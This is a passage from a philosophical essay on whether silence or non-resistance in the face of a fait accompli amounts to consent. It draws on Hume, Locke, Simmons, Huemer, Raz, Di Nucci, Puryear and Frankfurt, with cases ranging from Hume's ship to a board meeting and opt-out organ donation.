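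Changing who put the man in danger makes a larger difference. Suppose he fell from another vessel and the master pulled him unconscious from the water. As in Hume's version, he didn't choose to board and will drown if he leaves. But if he now promises to help at the pumps in return for his meals, he seems bound to do it, whereas he could break the same promise to an abductor. Enoch (2024) draws the same contrast in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*. A man who agrees to pay a thug for not beating him up owes the thug nothing, but if he hires a bodyguard, he owes the bodyguard his fee.

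Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, makes a related point about a struggling club owner who lets an unwelcome customer into the VIP area to avoid losing $1,000 in profit. The owner's consent is valid if the customer threatened to stop coming, but not if he threatened to spread false rumours. The owner would lose the same amount and acts just as voluntarily in both cases, so the difference must lie in whether the threat was legitimate.

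Terrible alternatives do not by themselves defeat consent. As with promises to brigands, it matters who made the alternatives terrible and whether he had a right to. This weakens Hume's comparison, because the prince may have done nothing to make the peasant poor. If the prince had offered fair terms and the peasant had accepted them, the peasant's poverty would not obviously cancel the agreement. But in Hume's example, the prince offers no terms for the peasant to accept. Likewise, if the master rescued a man, that removes one objection to an agreement between them, but the man does not promise to obey anyone by saying nothing and eating his dinner.

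A rescuer can also demand unfair terms. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Post et al. v. Jones et al* (December term, 1856) concerned the *Richmond*, a whaling ship wrecked on rocks near the Bering Strait in August 1849. Winter was at most twenty days away, and the nearest safe port was five thousand miles off. Three other whalers arrived, and their captains filled their holds with the *Richmond*'s oil after a mock auction on terms that suited them. One bid a dollar a barrel and the others seventy-five cents, and the ship and her tackle went for five dollars. None of the three had caused the wreck, and the *Richmond*'s captain had gone along with everything. The court still found no valid contract where one party had "absolute power, and the other no choice but submission". It treated the buyers as rescuers and let them keep half of what they had saved, plus something extra for carrying the owners'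 half home. The court added that it would enforce a salvage agreement if the rescuer had not used his power to make an unreasonable bargain.

The *International Convention on Salvage, 1989*, a treaty in force since 1996, contains similar rules. A tribunal may annul a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are inequitable, and a salvor may lose his payment if his own fault made the rescue necessary. The treaty also requires every ship's master to help people in danger of being lost at sea, if he can do so without serious danger to his vessel and the people on it, and gives him no right to payment from those whose lives he saves. If the master already has a duty to take the drowning man on board, he cannot demand lifelong obedience in return.

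The last variation changes what the master demands. On Hume's original ship, he might ask only that the man stay clear of the rigging in a storm and carry no flame near the gunpowder. The man ought to comply even if he openly rejects the master's authority, because otherwise he may kill everyone on board. His obligation therefore does not depend on consent. For the same reason, people who obey the laws against murder and arson under a usurper have not thereby accepted him. If the master instead demands service for life, the man's silence could not bind him, and it is doubtful whether an express promise could, even one he made on the quay while free to walk away.

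### The usurper whom nobody opposes

The usurper in paragraph 29 is much closer to a fait accompli than the more famous example of the ship. He banishes the lawful prince and the royal family and rules for ten or twelve years. He keeps his troops so well disciplined and his garrisons so well placed that nobody rebels or even murmurs against him, though the people abhor his treason in their hearts. Hume asks whether they have tacitly consented to his authority merely because they live under it from necessity.

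Hume's passenger was carried aboard the ship asleep, whereas the usurper's subjects stayed at home while the government changed around them, without anyone waiting for their answer. Leaving is hardly the issue for them, since they would be abandoning their own country to the man who took it. The usurper also has more supposed evidence of consent. The ship's master can cite only the passenger's presence on board, but the usurper can cite a decade without resistance or complaint, the kind of evidence used to defend any completed act by appeal to acquiescence. Hume makes this evidence as strong as it could be, and it still doesn't prove consent, because the usurper's garrisons explain why nobody resisted or complained.

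Locke would have agreed with this much, but the rest of the paragraph challenges his view. The native prince returns with an army raised abroad, and the people receive him with joy. Surely he has a better title than the usurper had. But if living under a ruler amounts to tacit consent, the people gave it to both men, so it cannot be what makes one of them lawful. In Hume's view, the people's welcome does not create the prince's title either, because they welcome him as already their sovereign by birth.

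A defender of consent could reply that joy makes the difference, since the people were merely quiet under the usurper but are also glad under the prince. Hume's condition about belief explains why joy is not enough. The prince's subjects are much like a bride who thinks that a contract between the two families has already made her a wife, and who goes happily to the wedding as a formality. She is willing, but she has not decided to marry, because she thinks there was nothing left to decide.

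Hume describes in paragraph 22 how a usurper's subjects can come to accept his family's rule. At first they obey from fear and necessity. Over the years they come to regard the family as their lawful rulers and obey willingly, because they think long possession has given it a title independent of their choice. So they cannot safely refuse at first, and later they don't think the choice is theirs. Locke would look for a period in between when the people were free to choose another government and knew it. Hume thinks such periods hardly ever occur, but that is a historical claim, and someone defending a particular ruler could try to show that his subjects had one.

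The ruler in paragraph 9 may not need so many garrisons. A bold and cunning man at the head of an army or a faction can often dominate a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. He does this by stopping his enemies from learning how many they are and giving them no time to assemble. Even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall, but "their ignorance of each other's intention keeps them in awe". Hume calls this ignorance the sole cause of the ruler's security, which is surely too strong a claim about a ruler whose army is loyal.

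Such a people could easily have removed the usurper if they had all acted at once, but anyone who acted alone could only have got himself killed. A people consents only through its individual members, so it is not enough to show that the population as a whole had the power to refuse. Each subject also sees his neighbours keeping quiet and may wrongly conclude that they are content. An outsider who takes the general silence as proof of general consent makes the same mistake.

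### Seven hundred and ten million

The usurper's subjects hate him, but most people seem to have been content with the Revolution of 1688, so it is a test of whether willing acquiescence comes any closer to consent. William of Orange landed in England with an army, James II fled, and early in 1689 a parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary. In the preface printed with the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke hopes to justify William's title by the consent of the people. He calls this the only title any lawful government has, and says that William has it "more fully and clearly, than any prince in Christendom".

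Hume warns his readers in paragraph 15 not to let the Revolution deceive them. It changed only the succession to the throne, and a majority of seven hundred people decided that change for nearly ten million. He doesn't doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", but they were given no choice. Once that majority had decided, the question was closed, and the authorities punished anyone who refused to submit to the new sovereign. Hume accepts this. He asks how else anyone could have settled the matter, and he later sides with those who say that the nation justly expelled James's family. He objects only to the idea that the people's consent made William king.

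Locke can reply that people may consent through representatives, and that a majority may decide for a whole society. But Dietrich (2014) points out in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* that Locke thinks a majority binds only those who have each agreed beforehand to be bound by it. To show that ten million people had agreed to this, Locke would have to show that they had consented to the government before 1688, and for most of them the only evidence is that they lived there. So his clearest example of popular consent depends on the inference from residence to consent that Hume rejects. And if the seven hundred did have the authority to decide, William had his title before the rest of the people acquiesced.

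Even willing acquiescence falls short of consent. Puryear borrows an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and is glad to stay. Puryear and Locke are right that he stays willingly. But he hasn't agreed to be locked in, and he can still demand the key if he wants to go home at midnight. Similarly, a subject who was pleased with William in 1689 but turned against him in 1690 would have found that he was not free to reject William's rule.

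### The willing settler and Dietrich's reply

Hume accepts that tacit consent is possible. In paragraph 27 he says that its truest form occurs when a foreigner settles in a country, knowing beforehand about the prince, the government and the laws he will have to obey. Unlike the passenger carried aboard asleep, the foreigner believes that the matter depends on him, and he could have stayed in the country he left.

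But Hume adds that rulers expect and rely on the settler's allegiance less than that of native subjects, although he gave it more voluntarily. His old prince still claims him, and if he is captured fighting for the new one, the law of every country condemns him. If people thought that consent creates allegiance, they would regard the settler as the most firmly bound subject.

Hume calls the people's consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. In paragraph 20 he says only that it has very seldom existed, so we must admit some other foundation. He finds one in society's need for order, with long possession helping to settle who should rule. Dietrich draws on this passage and accepts that people cannot consent unknowingly or without a feasible alternative to staying. In his view, this shows that hardly any state meets Locke's standard, but it does not refute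 the standard. Nor does it follow that governments must have some other foundation. Perhaps most of them have no right to obedience at all, a conclusion Dietrich is willing to accept.

Dietrich is right that a standard can be correct even if almost nobody meets it. But Hume also argues, in paragraph 46, that the general opinion of mankind is the only standard in moral questions, so a theory that conflicts with the practice of all nations and all ages must be mistaken. This will persuade only those who trust general opinion a good deal, and for much of history general opinion accepted slavery. Hume and Dietrich disagree about whether governments can have authority without consent, but they agree that most subjects have not given it.

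Dietrich also explains what a state would have to do to obtain consent. It could ask its citizens formally, or announce that it treats continued residence as approval, so that nobody could claim not to know. It would also have to offer real exits, including the right to emigrate, the right to secede and found a new state, and some place or parallel society for people who want no state.

Some people would still not get what they want. Dietrich imagines a socialist who stays because nobody else wants to found a socialist country with him and he likes his other options, including a newly founded vegan republic, even less. Dietrich thinks this man tacitly consents, because his fellow citizens have no duty to join his project and so have not deprived him of anything he was entitled to.

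Hume's usurper could easily post a notice on every church door declaring that anyone who remains in the country after a month accepts his rule. His subjects would then know how he interprets their staying, but they would be no closer to consenting. Unlike the socialist, they lack the option they want because the usurper wrongfully took it away by driving out their prince. To give them the exits that Dietrich requires, he would have to let whole provinces break away and invite the prince back.

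## When silence counts as a sign of consent

The usurper with his notice and the chairman of the board both interpret silence as agreement, but only the chairman seems entitled to. Anyone who treats non-resistance as consent therefore has to show that it is more like silence in the boardroom than silence under the usurper. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two cases, and in particular about whether silence counts as consent only if the silent person intends to consent.

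### Simmons's five conditions

The board meeting is Simmons's example, and he thinks we may take silence as a sign of consent when five conditions hold:

1. The occasion clearly calls for people to consent or refuse, and they are aware of this.
2. They have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
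5. Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

The first three conditions rule out cases where silence may show only a misunderstanding. A board member might say nothing because she thinks the chairman is only wondering aloud about Tuesdays, because she doesn't know that members may object, or because she believes she can send in an objection next week.

The conditions about ease and harm protect people who fully understand the question. Simmons illustrates them by changing what objectors must do or suffer. If the chairman asks them to show their dissent by cutting off an arm at the elbow, objecting is neither easy nor safe. Simmons says the same of a board whose members can object only by resigning and losing their company benefits. If tradition requires objectors to turn a perfect back handspring, objecting is safe, but few members could manage it. If the chairman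 is also the local magistrate, and always dismisses and imprisons objectors, anyone can object, but the consequences are severe. The chairman may not take silence as consent in any of these cases. But a member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes him nervous, or because he wants a lift to the station afterwards, has consented. Simmons admits that he cannot draw a clear line between consequences as minor as losing a lift and those as serious as prison.

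The example about resigning raises a problem for Locke, whose landowner can refuse the government only by giving up his land. That is surely no easier than giving up a seat on a board. Simmons makes a similar point about emigration. Even if a government offered every adult a formal choice between staying and leaving, and helped poor people to go, most of those who left would lose the home, family and friends they value above all else. That loss may be so great that staying is not a sign of consent, although Puryear defends the view that residents do consent.

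Simmons expects some readers to reject the condition about harm. They might say that the frightened board members do consent, but that their consent does not bind them. He prefers to say that they have not consented, because we understand consent as a free choice, but he concedes that ordinary language favours neither description. The argument from non-resistance fails for people in their position on either description. If they have not consented, non-resistance is not always a sign of acceptance. If they have, acceptance does not always change rights.

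Simmons does not think injustice by itself has the same effect as a threat. The American philosopher John Rawls argued that unjust institutions are a kind of extortion, so people acquire no obligations by acquiescing in them or even consenting to them. Simmons replies that an institution may do violence to some people while leaving others free to accept or reject it. Those others can consent to it, just as they can bind themselves by a promise to a villain, though their duty to oppose injustice may outweigh the obligation. This seems right about consent, but it gives little help to a defender of a fait accompli, who still has to show that the people affected were free to reject it.

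Simmons says that the silent board members give the chairman the right to reschedule the meeting, which he normally lacks, and also take on an obligation to attend on Tuesday. Furner makes a different criticism of this example in *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* (2010), arguing that the members cannot be consenting to both. Board members already have to attend mandatory meetings. Once the chairman has the right to choose the day, they have to come whether or not they agree to, so their silence can give him only that right.

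This shows how much of the members' obligation comes from their position on the board. Furner adds that board members have a duty to respond when their chairman makes a proposal through the proper channels, whereas passers-by have no duty to answer a street trader who offers them goods. He thinks a duty to answer can make silence binding without turning it into consent.

The street trader is also a problem for the five conditions. Suppose he announces that everyone within earshot who doesn't say no in the next minute has bought a melon. People hear him, know how to refuse, can refuse easily, and have nothing to fear from refusing. Yet nobody who walks past in silence owes him for a melon. Simmons can answer that the occasion does not call for consent or refusal, because the trader has no standing to demand an answer. That is a good answer, but it makes the first condition more demanding than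 it looked. One person may treat another's silence as an answer only if some existing practice or relationship between them gives him the right to ask.

### Approving, being committed and consenting

People who do not resist a fait accompli sometimes also welcome it, use it or defend it in public. Simmons distinguishes signs of consent from acts that merely imply consent, which makes it possible to describe such conduct without calling it consent. A sign of consent is conduct that, given the context and its conventions, expresses an intention to consent. An act can imply consent in three ways.

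An act may show that a person would have consented if someone had asked. It may also commit him to consenting, in the sense that the act would be pointless or foolish unless he was prepared to consent. Simmons's example is a man who argues at length that only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government. An act may also bind a person morally as consent would. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though he never agreed to, perhaps because he is benefiting from an arrangement the other players keep going.

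Someone who cheers at the news of a fait accompli has probably shown hypothetical consent, meaning that he would have agreed to it if asked. If he then publicly dismisses all objections, he will look foolish objecting later. And if he profits from the new arrangement while others bear its burdens, he may owe them something. But he may have done all this without giving permission.

Simmons also distinguishes consent as an attitude from consent as an act. A person who approves of something "consents" to it in the first sense. Only the act can create rights and obligations, and it does so whatever the person feels. Simmons thinks that the political theorist John Plamenatz confused the two when he argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. People usually vote for a candidate partly because they approve of him, but the average voter does not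 intend to consent to anything. In another book, *Man and Society*, Plamenatz called what voters give "indirect consent" and held that people who abstain give it too.

Simmons distrusts such adjectives and quotes Jeremy Bentham's joke about them. An English judge had declared that the people were bound only by laws that had the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom. Bentham imagined a ruler of Morocco congratulating his subjects on the same good fortune, since he made all their laws as their virtual representative.

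The distinction between attitude and act also defeats one common argument against consent. Critics since Hume have said it would be ludicrous to suppose that the spies, gangsters and revolutionaries living in a country consent to its government. Simmons answers that this shows only that they disapprove of it. A gangster who once swore allegiance has consented, even if it sounds odd to say so. So neither hatred of a new order nor contentment with it proves whether people consented to it.

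### Whether an objection could have changed anything

Suppose that whenever the chairman invites objections, he listens politely, writes them down and then does what he had already decided to do. The members know this. They understand the proposal, have time to object and can do so easily and safely. But a member who says nothing may see no point in speaking. Simmons could again reply that such an occasion does not really call for consent, but his conditions do not require that an objection be able to change the outcome.

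In *The Problem of Political Authority*, Huemer (2013), an American philosopher who argues that no government has authority over anyone, sets four conditions for a valid agreement. People must have a reasonable way of opting out. Explicit dissent overrides any claim that a person implicitly consented. An action communicates agreement only if the person believed that the agreement would not be imposed on him if he acted otherwise. The obligations must also be mutual and conditional, so that neither party has to keep an agreement that the other rejects.

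Huemer considers several ways in which people might agree without saying so, and the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics gives examples. People may fail to object when asked, or accept a benefit, as when a diner orders food and so agrees to pay for it. They may also stay at a party after the host has said that everyone who stays must help tidy up, or join a game knowing that each player gives the winner a pound. In the last two cases, people can avoid the obligation by going home or not playing. Huemer argues that citizens, by contrast, cannot opt out of the state without giving up things they have a right to. He adds that the state ignores explicit refusals, imposes its laws on people almost whatever they do, and officially denies that it has obligations to individuals.

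Huemer words the condition about imposition in two ways. *Beyond Government Authority*, a Cato Institute review of the book, quotes a passage in which he requires that the person "can reasonably be assumed to believe" that the scheme would not be imposed on him if he acted differently, so the condition depends on what an observer could reasonably think the person believes. In his own summary, Huemer refers only to what the person believed, which is closer to Hume's remark that tacit consent requires someone to imagine that the matter depends on his choice.

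The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a host shows his guest that the door is unlocked, but the guest privately suspects a trick and stays because he thinks he is trapped. The host can reasonably but mistakenly believe that the guest is staying by choice. Neither version requires that the person could actually have avoided the scheme. But if everyone knows that he couldn't, nobody can reasonably suppose that he thought he could.

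Huemer argues that a person's failure to object to laws and taxes does not imply that he agrees to them, because almost everyone knows that the state will impose them whether or not he objects. The argument is even stronger for a fait accompli, because nobody can prevent something that has already happened, whereas a citizen who dislikes a tax may at least hope to get it repealed.

Suppose the board decides by majority, and a member knows that her nine colleagues all want to meet on Tuesday. The meeting will move whatever she says, so on Huemer's account her silence does not show that she agrees. She still has to attend, which might suggest that Huemer's condition is too strict for groups. But he can explain her obligation without appealing to her silence, because she agreed to abide by the board's decisions when she joined it. People who never joined anything have made no earlier agreement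 that could explain such an obligation, and in a large population almost everybody also knows that one more objection will make no difference.

### Consent without intention

Simmons requires people to intend to consent, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz requires only that they hold certain beliefs. The web summary *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* reproduces his definition from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under this definition, a person consents by any action or omission she undertakes in the belief that it will change another person's rights and duties (their "normative situation"). She must also believe that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand this. In Raz's example, a notice in a park says that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors who know what entering means have consented to the rules,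 even if they go in only to enjoy themselves, with no thought of taking on an obligation.

On this definition, someone could consent by silence even if agreeing was not her purpose, as long as she believed that her silence would change somebody's rights. A person who hears of a fait accompli and thinks the matter is closed does not believe her silence will change anyone's rights.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, thinks that a person can consent without either the intention or the belief. He changes the board meeting example so that one member is daydreaming. The chairman clearly announces the Tuesday meeting and asks for objections, but the daydreamer hears none of it. When he finds out later, his colleagues might well tell him that he consented by not objecting and now has to attend. Simmons and another American philosopher, Joel Feinberg, had called unintentional consent absurd, but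 Edward sees nothing in the ordinary meaning of "consent" that excludes this example.

The daydreamer in Edward's example accepted no document that mentioned Tuesday, so his case differs from that of someone who signs a contract without reading the small print. The signer intentionally accepts a document that specifies what he is agreeing to, and Edward is willing to count that as intentional consent.

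If people can consent without intending to, others might acquire claims over their time, bodies and property without their noticing. Edward answers that a requirement of responsibility can protect people from this, so a requirement of intention isn't needed. The daydreamer is responsible for his silence because he could have paid attention, whereas a member who had fainted would not be. Edward adds that people can deliberately make unintentional consent possible. For example, someone might join a board under a contract that counts silence as consent, whatever the silent member intends, once the chairman has made a clear proposal and invited objections. Edward sees no reason why we couldn't change our rights in this way, since we can change them in so many other ways by intentional consent.

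Simmons requires intention for a political reason. People like to base political obligation on consent because this protects them from becoming bound to a government unknowingly or against their will, and they would lose that protection if they could consent unintentionally. Edward replies that unintentional consent might create some obligations but never political ones. Other kinds of consent also fail to oblige, such as a child's consent to hard labour. This reply is reasonable, but it means a government gains nothing from his argument. Even if the daydreamer is obliged to come on Tuesday, Edward can still say that nobody becomes a subject by failing to pay attention.

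It is also doubtful that the daydreamer consented at all. A board member has a duty to listen and respond, and Furner's distinction suggests that his silence may bind him because of that duty, without being consent. A colleague who knew he had been daydreaming would more naturally tell him that he should have been listening than that he had agreed. Furner traces tacit consent to the Roman law idea of a tacit declaration of will. *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* argues that such a declaration can be a fiction, but that theorists of political obligation have no justification for letting tacit consent be one too.

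### Having access to dissent

Di Nucci argues in *Consent ain't anything* that consent is neither an attitude nor an action. In his view, someone who has access to dissent and does not dissent has consented, whatever is going on in her mind. In one of his examples, a parent lies on the sofa watching football while a teenage daughter talks about where she is going that evening and with whom. The parent forms no opinion but would speak up on hearing something alarming. In another, a driver asks her passenger which of two routes to take, and he is still undecided when they reach the turning, so she picks one. In both cases, it seems fair to say that the silent person consented and could not later complain of not having agreed.

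These examples depend on what Di Nucci means by access. The person must be able to use the information, so a written notice is not enough for someone who cannot read. The responsible institution must have made a reasonable effort to inform her, and a reasonable amount of time must have passed since both the change and that effort. Di Nucci adds that fear and poverty can restrict access, and that a bride who says yes under a threat of violence has not consented.

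Di Nucci's account can be stricter than one based on approval. Suppose Anna and Lena, who live in Vienna, read in the newspaper on Sunday evening that Austria has introduced an opt-out system of organ donation, under which doctors may use the organs of anyone who has not registered an objection. Anna likes the idea and decides not to opt out. Lena wants to find out more first. Both die in a car crash the next morning. If the newspaper had only just reported the change, Di Nucci thinks neither woman had consented, because neither had enough time to make an informed decision. He admits that some people may find this counterintuitive in Anna's case, but considers it a good result because the institution had not yet done its part.

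Di Nucci also claims that a person's silence reveals how much her preference matters to her, because it wasn't strong enough to make her dissent. How much it reveals depends on how much trouble it would have been to dissent. A comparison of organ donor systems that he cites suggests that even a little trouble can stop people. Among the countries where people had to sign up, the Netherlands had the highest rate of effective consent, at 27.5 percent. Among those where people had to opt out, Sweden had the lowest, at 85.9 percent. Many people in both countries probably did nothing, which the law counted as consent in Sweden but not in the Netherlands. This is a more likely explanation than Swedes being three times as willing to donate as the Dutch.

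Di Nucci can accept this, because he doesn't think consent has to reflect approval. But someone who uses his account to show that people have accepted a fait accompli cannot also treat their silence as evidence that they approve of it.

The political philosopher Matej Cíbik uses a similar idea to defend the legitimacy of governments. In *Tacit Consent Revisited* (2020), he requires that people living in a state can inform themselves freely and have plenty of ways to show that they oppose their government. If they then choose not to dissent, they tacitly consent and so make the government legitimate. His later article *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (2022) also defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, and contrasts this with Locke's and Socrates's appeals to residence.

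This improves on residence as a sign of consent, because Hume's peasant would no longer have to learn a foreign language and leave his family to refuse. He could join a march, sign a petition or support an opposition party instead. Years of silence are better evidence of consent in a country where people can safely do these things than under the usurper's garrisons.

Displaying dissent is not the same as refusing, however. A government might permit every march and change nothing, and Huemer would say that someone who stayed at home may have thought marching was useless. Cíbik could answer that governments in free countries do fall when enough people oppose them, so if a whole people stays quiet, this shows that they could have changed their government and chose not to. But each person consents only for himself, and he may have stayed quiet because he expected everyone else to do the same.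 On this account, the people who do march have not tacitly consented, so the government's authority over them would have to come from something other than their own consent.

### Three cases

These accounts differ most clearly when we apply them to the same cases. In the first, a company that stores photographs emails its users that new terms will take effect in thirty days, and that anyone who still has an account then will have accepted them. A user sees the email, does not open it and keeps his account. In the second, the chairman who is also a magistrate asks for objections to the Tuesday meeting, and everyone is too frightened of prison to speak. In the third, the chairman announces that he sold the company's old warehouse last week without authority and that the buyer has already demolished it. He asks whether anyone objects. The members have plenty of time to object and no reason to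 be afraid, but they stay silent.

| Account | What silence needs in order to be consent | New terms | Frightened meeting | Demolished warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | An intention to consent, and the five conditions | No, if the user did not know what the email asked | No | Not to the sale |
| Raz | A belief that the silence will change rights and that others will understand this | Only if the user believed that keeping the account meant accepting | Possibly, though it may not bind | Not if members think the matter is closed |
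| Huemer | A reasonable way out, and a belief that acting otherwise would avoid the imposition | Only if the user knew he could avoid the terms by leaving, and could reasonably leave | No | Not to the sale |
| Edward | Responsibility for the silence | Probably, because the user could have read the email | Probably not | Not to the sale |
| Di Nucci | Access to dissent | Yes, for minor changes | No | Depends on what dissent must be able to achieve |
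| Cíbik | Free information and ample options for dissent | Yes, if users can easily object | No | Depends on what dissent must be able to achieve |

Some of these answers apply an account to cases its author didn't have in mind. Cíbik, for example, writes only about governments, so the answers in his row are based on treating the company and the board as if they governed people.

Di Nucci says that banks, phone companies and social networks change their terms so often that it would be irrational to spend one's free time reading them, and he thinks that people who are indifferent to minor changes consent to them. Simmons's requirement of awareness seems too strict here. A user who has ignored twenty emails about changed terms knows roughly what the next one will contain, and when he opened the account he probably agreed that the company could change its terms by giving notice. He is similar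 to Edward's board member who agrees in advance that his silence will count as consent.

An advance agreement of this kind must have limits. Di Nucci discusses a householder who knows nothing about boilers and lets a plumber do whatever the repair requires. If the repair turns out unusually complicated or expensive, the plumber is expected to ask again. Similarly, the company may rely on silence when it changes its billing date, but hardly when it gives itself the right to sell users' family photographs. Huemer's condition about opting out helps explain the difference. The user has no right to the company's storage, but if he can refuse the new terms only by losing his photographs, he has to give up something that belongs to him.

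Huemer's condition about imposition does not explain why silence fails to be consent in the frightened meeting, because the members may know that a single objection would stop the chairman's plan. They stay silent because of what would happen to the objector, so what matters is that they have no reasonable way out. People lack a real opportunity to refuse when objecting is either too dangerous or useless. Raz's definition does not by itself exclude the frightened members, because they may believe that their silence gives the chairman a right. It defines only what it is to give consent, so explaining why theirs does not bind them would require a further rule about threats.

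One of the members may prefer Tuesdays and would have stayed silent anyway, but the chairman cannot distinguish him from the others. Simmons allows that silence can count even when his conditions fail, provided the person somehow confirms that he meant it as consent. This member could tell his colleagues later, once it was safe to disagree, that he had meant to agree. If he said so while the chairman could still imprison him, his statement would be as hard to interpret as his silence.

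The demolished warehouse is the closest of the three to a fait accompli. The chairman can appear to meet all five of Simmons's conditions by asking clearly, allowing a week for replies and punishing nobody. But consent in Simmons's sense gives someone a right to act, and the chairman has already acted. The members also know that objecting can't bring the warehouse back, so Huemer would not take their silence as agreement to the sale.

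The board members might still consent to something else by staying silent. If the chairman asks them to release him from paying for the warehouse, they can prevent that by saying no. By staying silent, they could then give up their claim for compensation, although they never agreed to the sale. They could also permit him to sell a second warehouse if he asked before selling it and they said nothing. But he would have to ask these questions separately. If he only asks for objections to the completed sale, the members may reasonably think he is just informing them of it.

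The chairman might instead announce the sale while the buyer is still willing to cancel it, which means it is not yet a fait accompli. An objection could then reverse the sale, and if the members knew this, their silence would be much closer to agreement.

For Di Nucci and Cíbik, the answer depends on what they mean by dissent. The more plausible reading is that people have access to dissent only if they can use it to stop or reverse the thing in question. Di Nucci's discussion of organ donation fits this reading, because doctors could not have taken Lena's organs if she had sent in the form in time. If dissent only meant saying that one objects, the silent members would have had access to it and consented to the sale. That can't be right, because the more hopeless people thought it was to complain, the fewer would do so and the more would count as consenting. Anyone who expected opposition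 could then improve his chances of obtaining consent by making his action irreversible before announcing it.

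## Whether someone who could not refuse can still consent

Some people who learn of an irreversible act may be delighted, and would have agreed to it beforehand if asked. It seems odd to say that they can't have consented merely because a refusal they had no wish to make would have been useless. Puryear argues that being unable to refuse makes no difference to people who want the thing anyway. If he is right, someone defending a fait accompli would have to show only that most people were happy with the result, not that they could have refused it.

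### The locked room

Locke's example of the man in the locked room seems to support Puryear. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, a man is carried into the room asleep and is glad to wake beside someone he has longed to see. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily, though he is "not at liberty not to stay". He stays voluntarily because he prefers to stay, but he is not at liberty because he could not leave if his preference changed. In the same way, a paralysed man who would rather sit than move sits voluntarily.

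Locke's man and Hume's passenger both wake in places they cannot leave, but the passenger has no reason to be glad of it, and he can see the ocean around him. Locke's man has not yet tried the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* points out that he neither knows nor believes that he is unable to leave. He mistakenly imagines that the matter depends on his choice, so he meets Hume's condition for tacit consent, while the passenger does not. If someone tells him the door is locked, he may go on preferring to stay, but he can no longer think that staying is up to him. People who know that they face a fait accompli likewise cannot think that the matter depends on their choice.

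Puryear uses Locke's example of a man in a locked room to show that a person can stay freely without being able to leave. He says in a note that "free" and "voluntary" can count as equivalent for his purposes, but Locke devised the example to show that they differ. In the *Second Treatise*, Locke also says that we cannot suppose a conquered people have chosen their government until they are at liberty to choose it. If "liberty" means the same there as in the example, the man stays voluntarily but lacks the liberty that consent to a government requires.

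### Frankfurt's hidden mechanism

Modern philosophers know this kind of example mainly from Harry Frankfurt. His *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt first imagines that Jones has decided to do something when another man threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones acts from fear alone, he is hardly responsible. But if he acts on his earlier decision, the threat doesn't reduce his responsibility, even though he would have given in to it.

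One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to act in a certain way but would rather not reveal this. If Black can tell, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face, that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, he will use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to change the decision. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. Frankfurt concludes that we should excuse a person only if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

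We can build a similar case about consent. A surgeon gives a patient a consent form, and an assistant stands ready to drug him into signing if he hesitates. The patient reads the form, wants the operation and signs without being drugged. He could not have avoided signing, yet it is hard to deny that he consented. So a follower of Hume cannot simply assert that consent requires the power to refuse.

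Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's examples. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one reply: Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he still has a slight alternative. Puryear thinks his defence will fail only for committed incompatibilists, usually defined as people who think free will and determinism cannot both exist. But *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* is by a compatibilist who thinks Frankfurt's argument is a bad one, so there may be more doubters than Puryear suggests. The patient's signature seems to me a good enough example to grant Puryear the point and see how far it supports his argument.

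### Puryear's three premises

Puryear defends the residence theory, the view that adults consent to a state's lawful actions by continuing to live there. Its critics say that consent must be intentional, informed and voluntary, and that most people's residence is none of these. He argues that each requirement is weaker than the critics think.

Puryear first argues that a person can consent without intending to. Outside a port terminal in Barbados, he saw a sign announcing that anyone who entered was consenting to screening or inspection. He understood it and went in. He intended to reach the streets of Bridgetown, not to consent to anything, but he could hardly have complained if an official had searched him. Like Raz's visitor to the park, he knew what entering meant, and that was enough for consent. Simmons came to require only that a person intend to *communicate* consent, partly because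 someone can bind himself by an insincere yes. The terminal is a counterexample to this requirement too, since Puryear was not trying to tell the officials anything.

People who consent by inaction may not need to intend the inaction. In Puryear's version of Huemer's party example, the host announces that anyone who stays past ten agrees to have the cleaning charged to their own credit card. A guest hears this, gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. He had meant to leave earlier, but the host may still charge him. Puryear thinks residence is similar, because people mostly remain in their country without deciding to.

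Puryear's argument about knowledge builds on one by Harry Beran, another defender of consent theory. Beran claimed that educated adults know three things: that by remaining in a state when they come of age they accept full membership, that accepting membership in an association with rules obliges them to keep the rules, and that the state is such an association. He considered them negligent if they failed to conclude that remaining obliges them to keep the state's rules. Simmons answered that ordinary people don't behave as though coming of age were a sharp break in their political lives. Puryear agrees that many may not know the first of Beran's premises but thinks they should, because they know they come under foreign laws when they travel.

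The last premise concerns freedom, and Puryear holds that a person stays voluntarily if he wants to stay, whether or not he could leave. He thinks most Americans do want to live in the United States, and guesses that fewer than ten percent would rather live elsewhere but cannot leave. Those few have not consented by residing there. He cites no survey for this figure, and he counts people who stay out of "even just inertia" among those who want to stay, which increases the number he can count as willing.

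### Attractive in absolute terms

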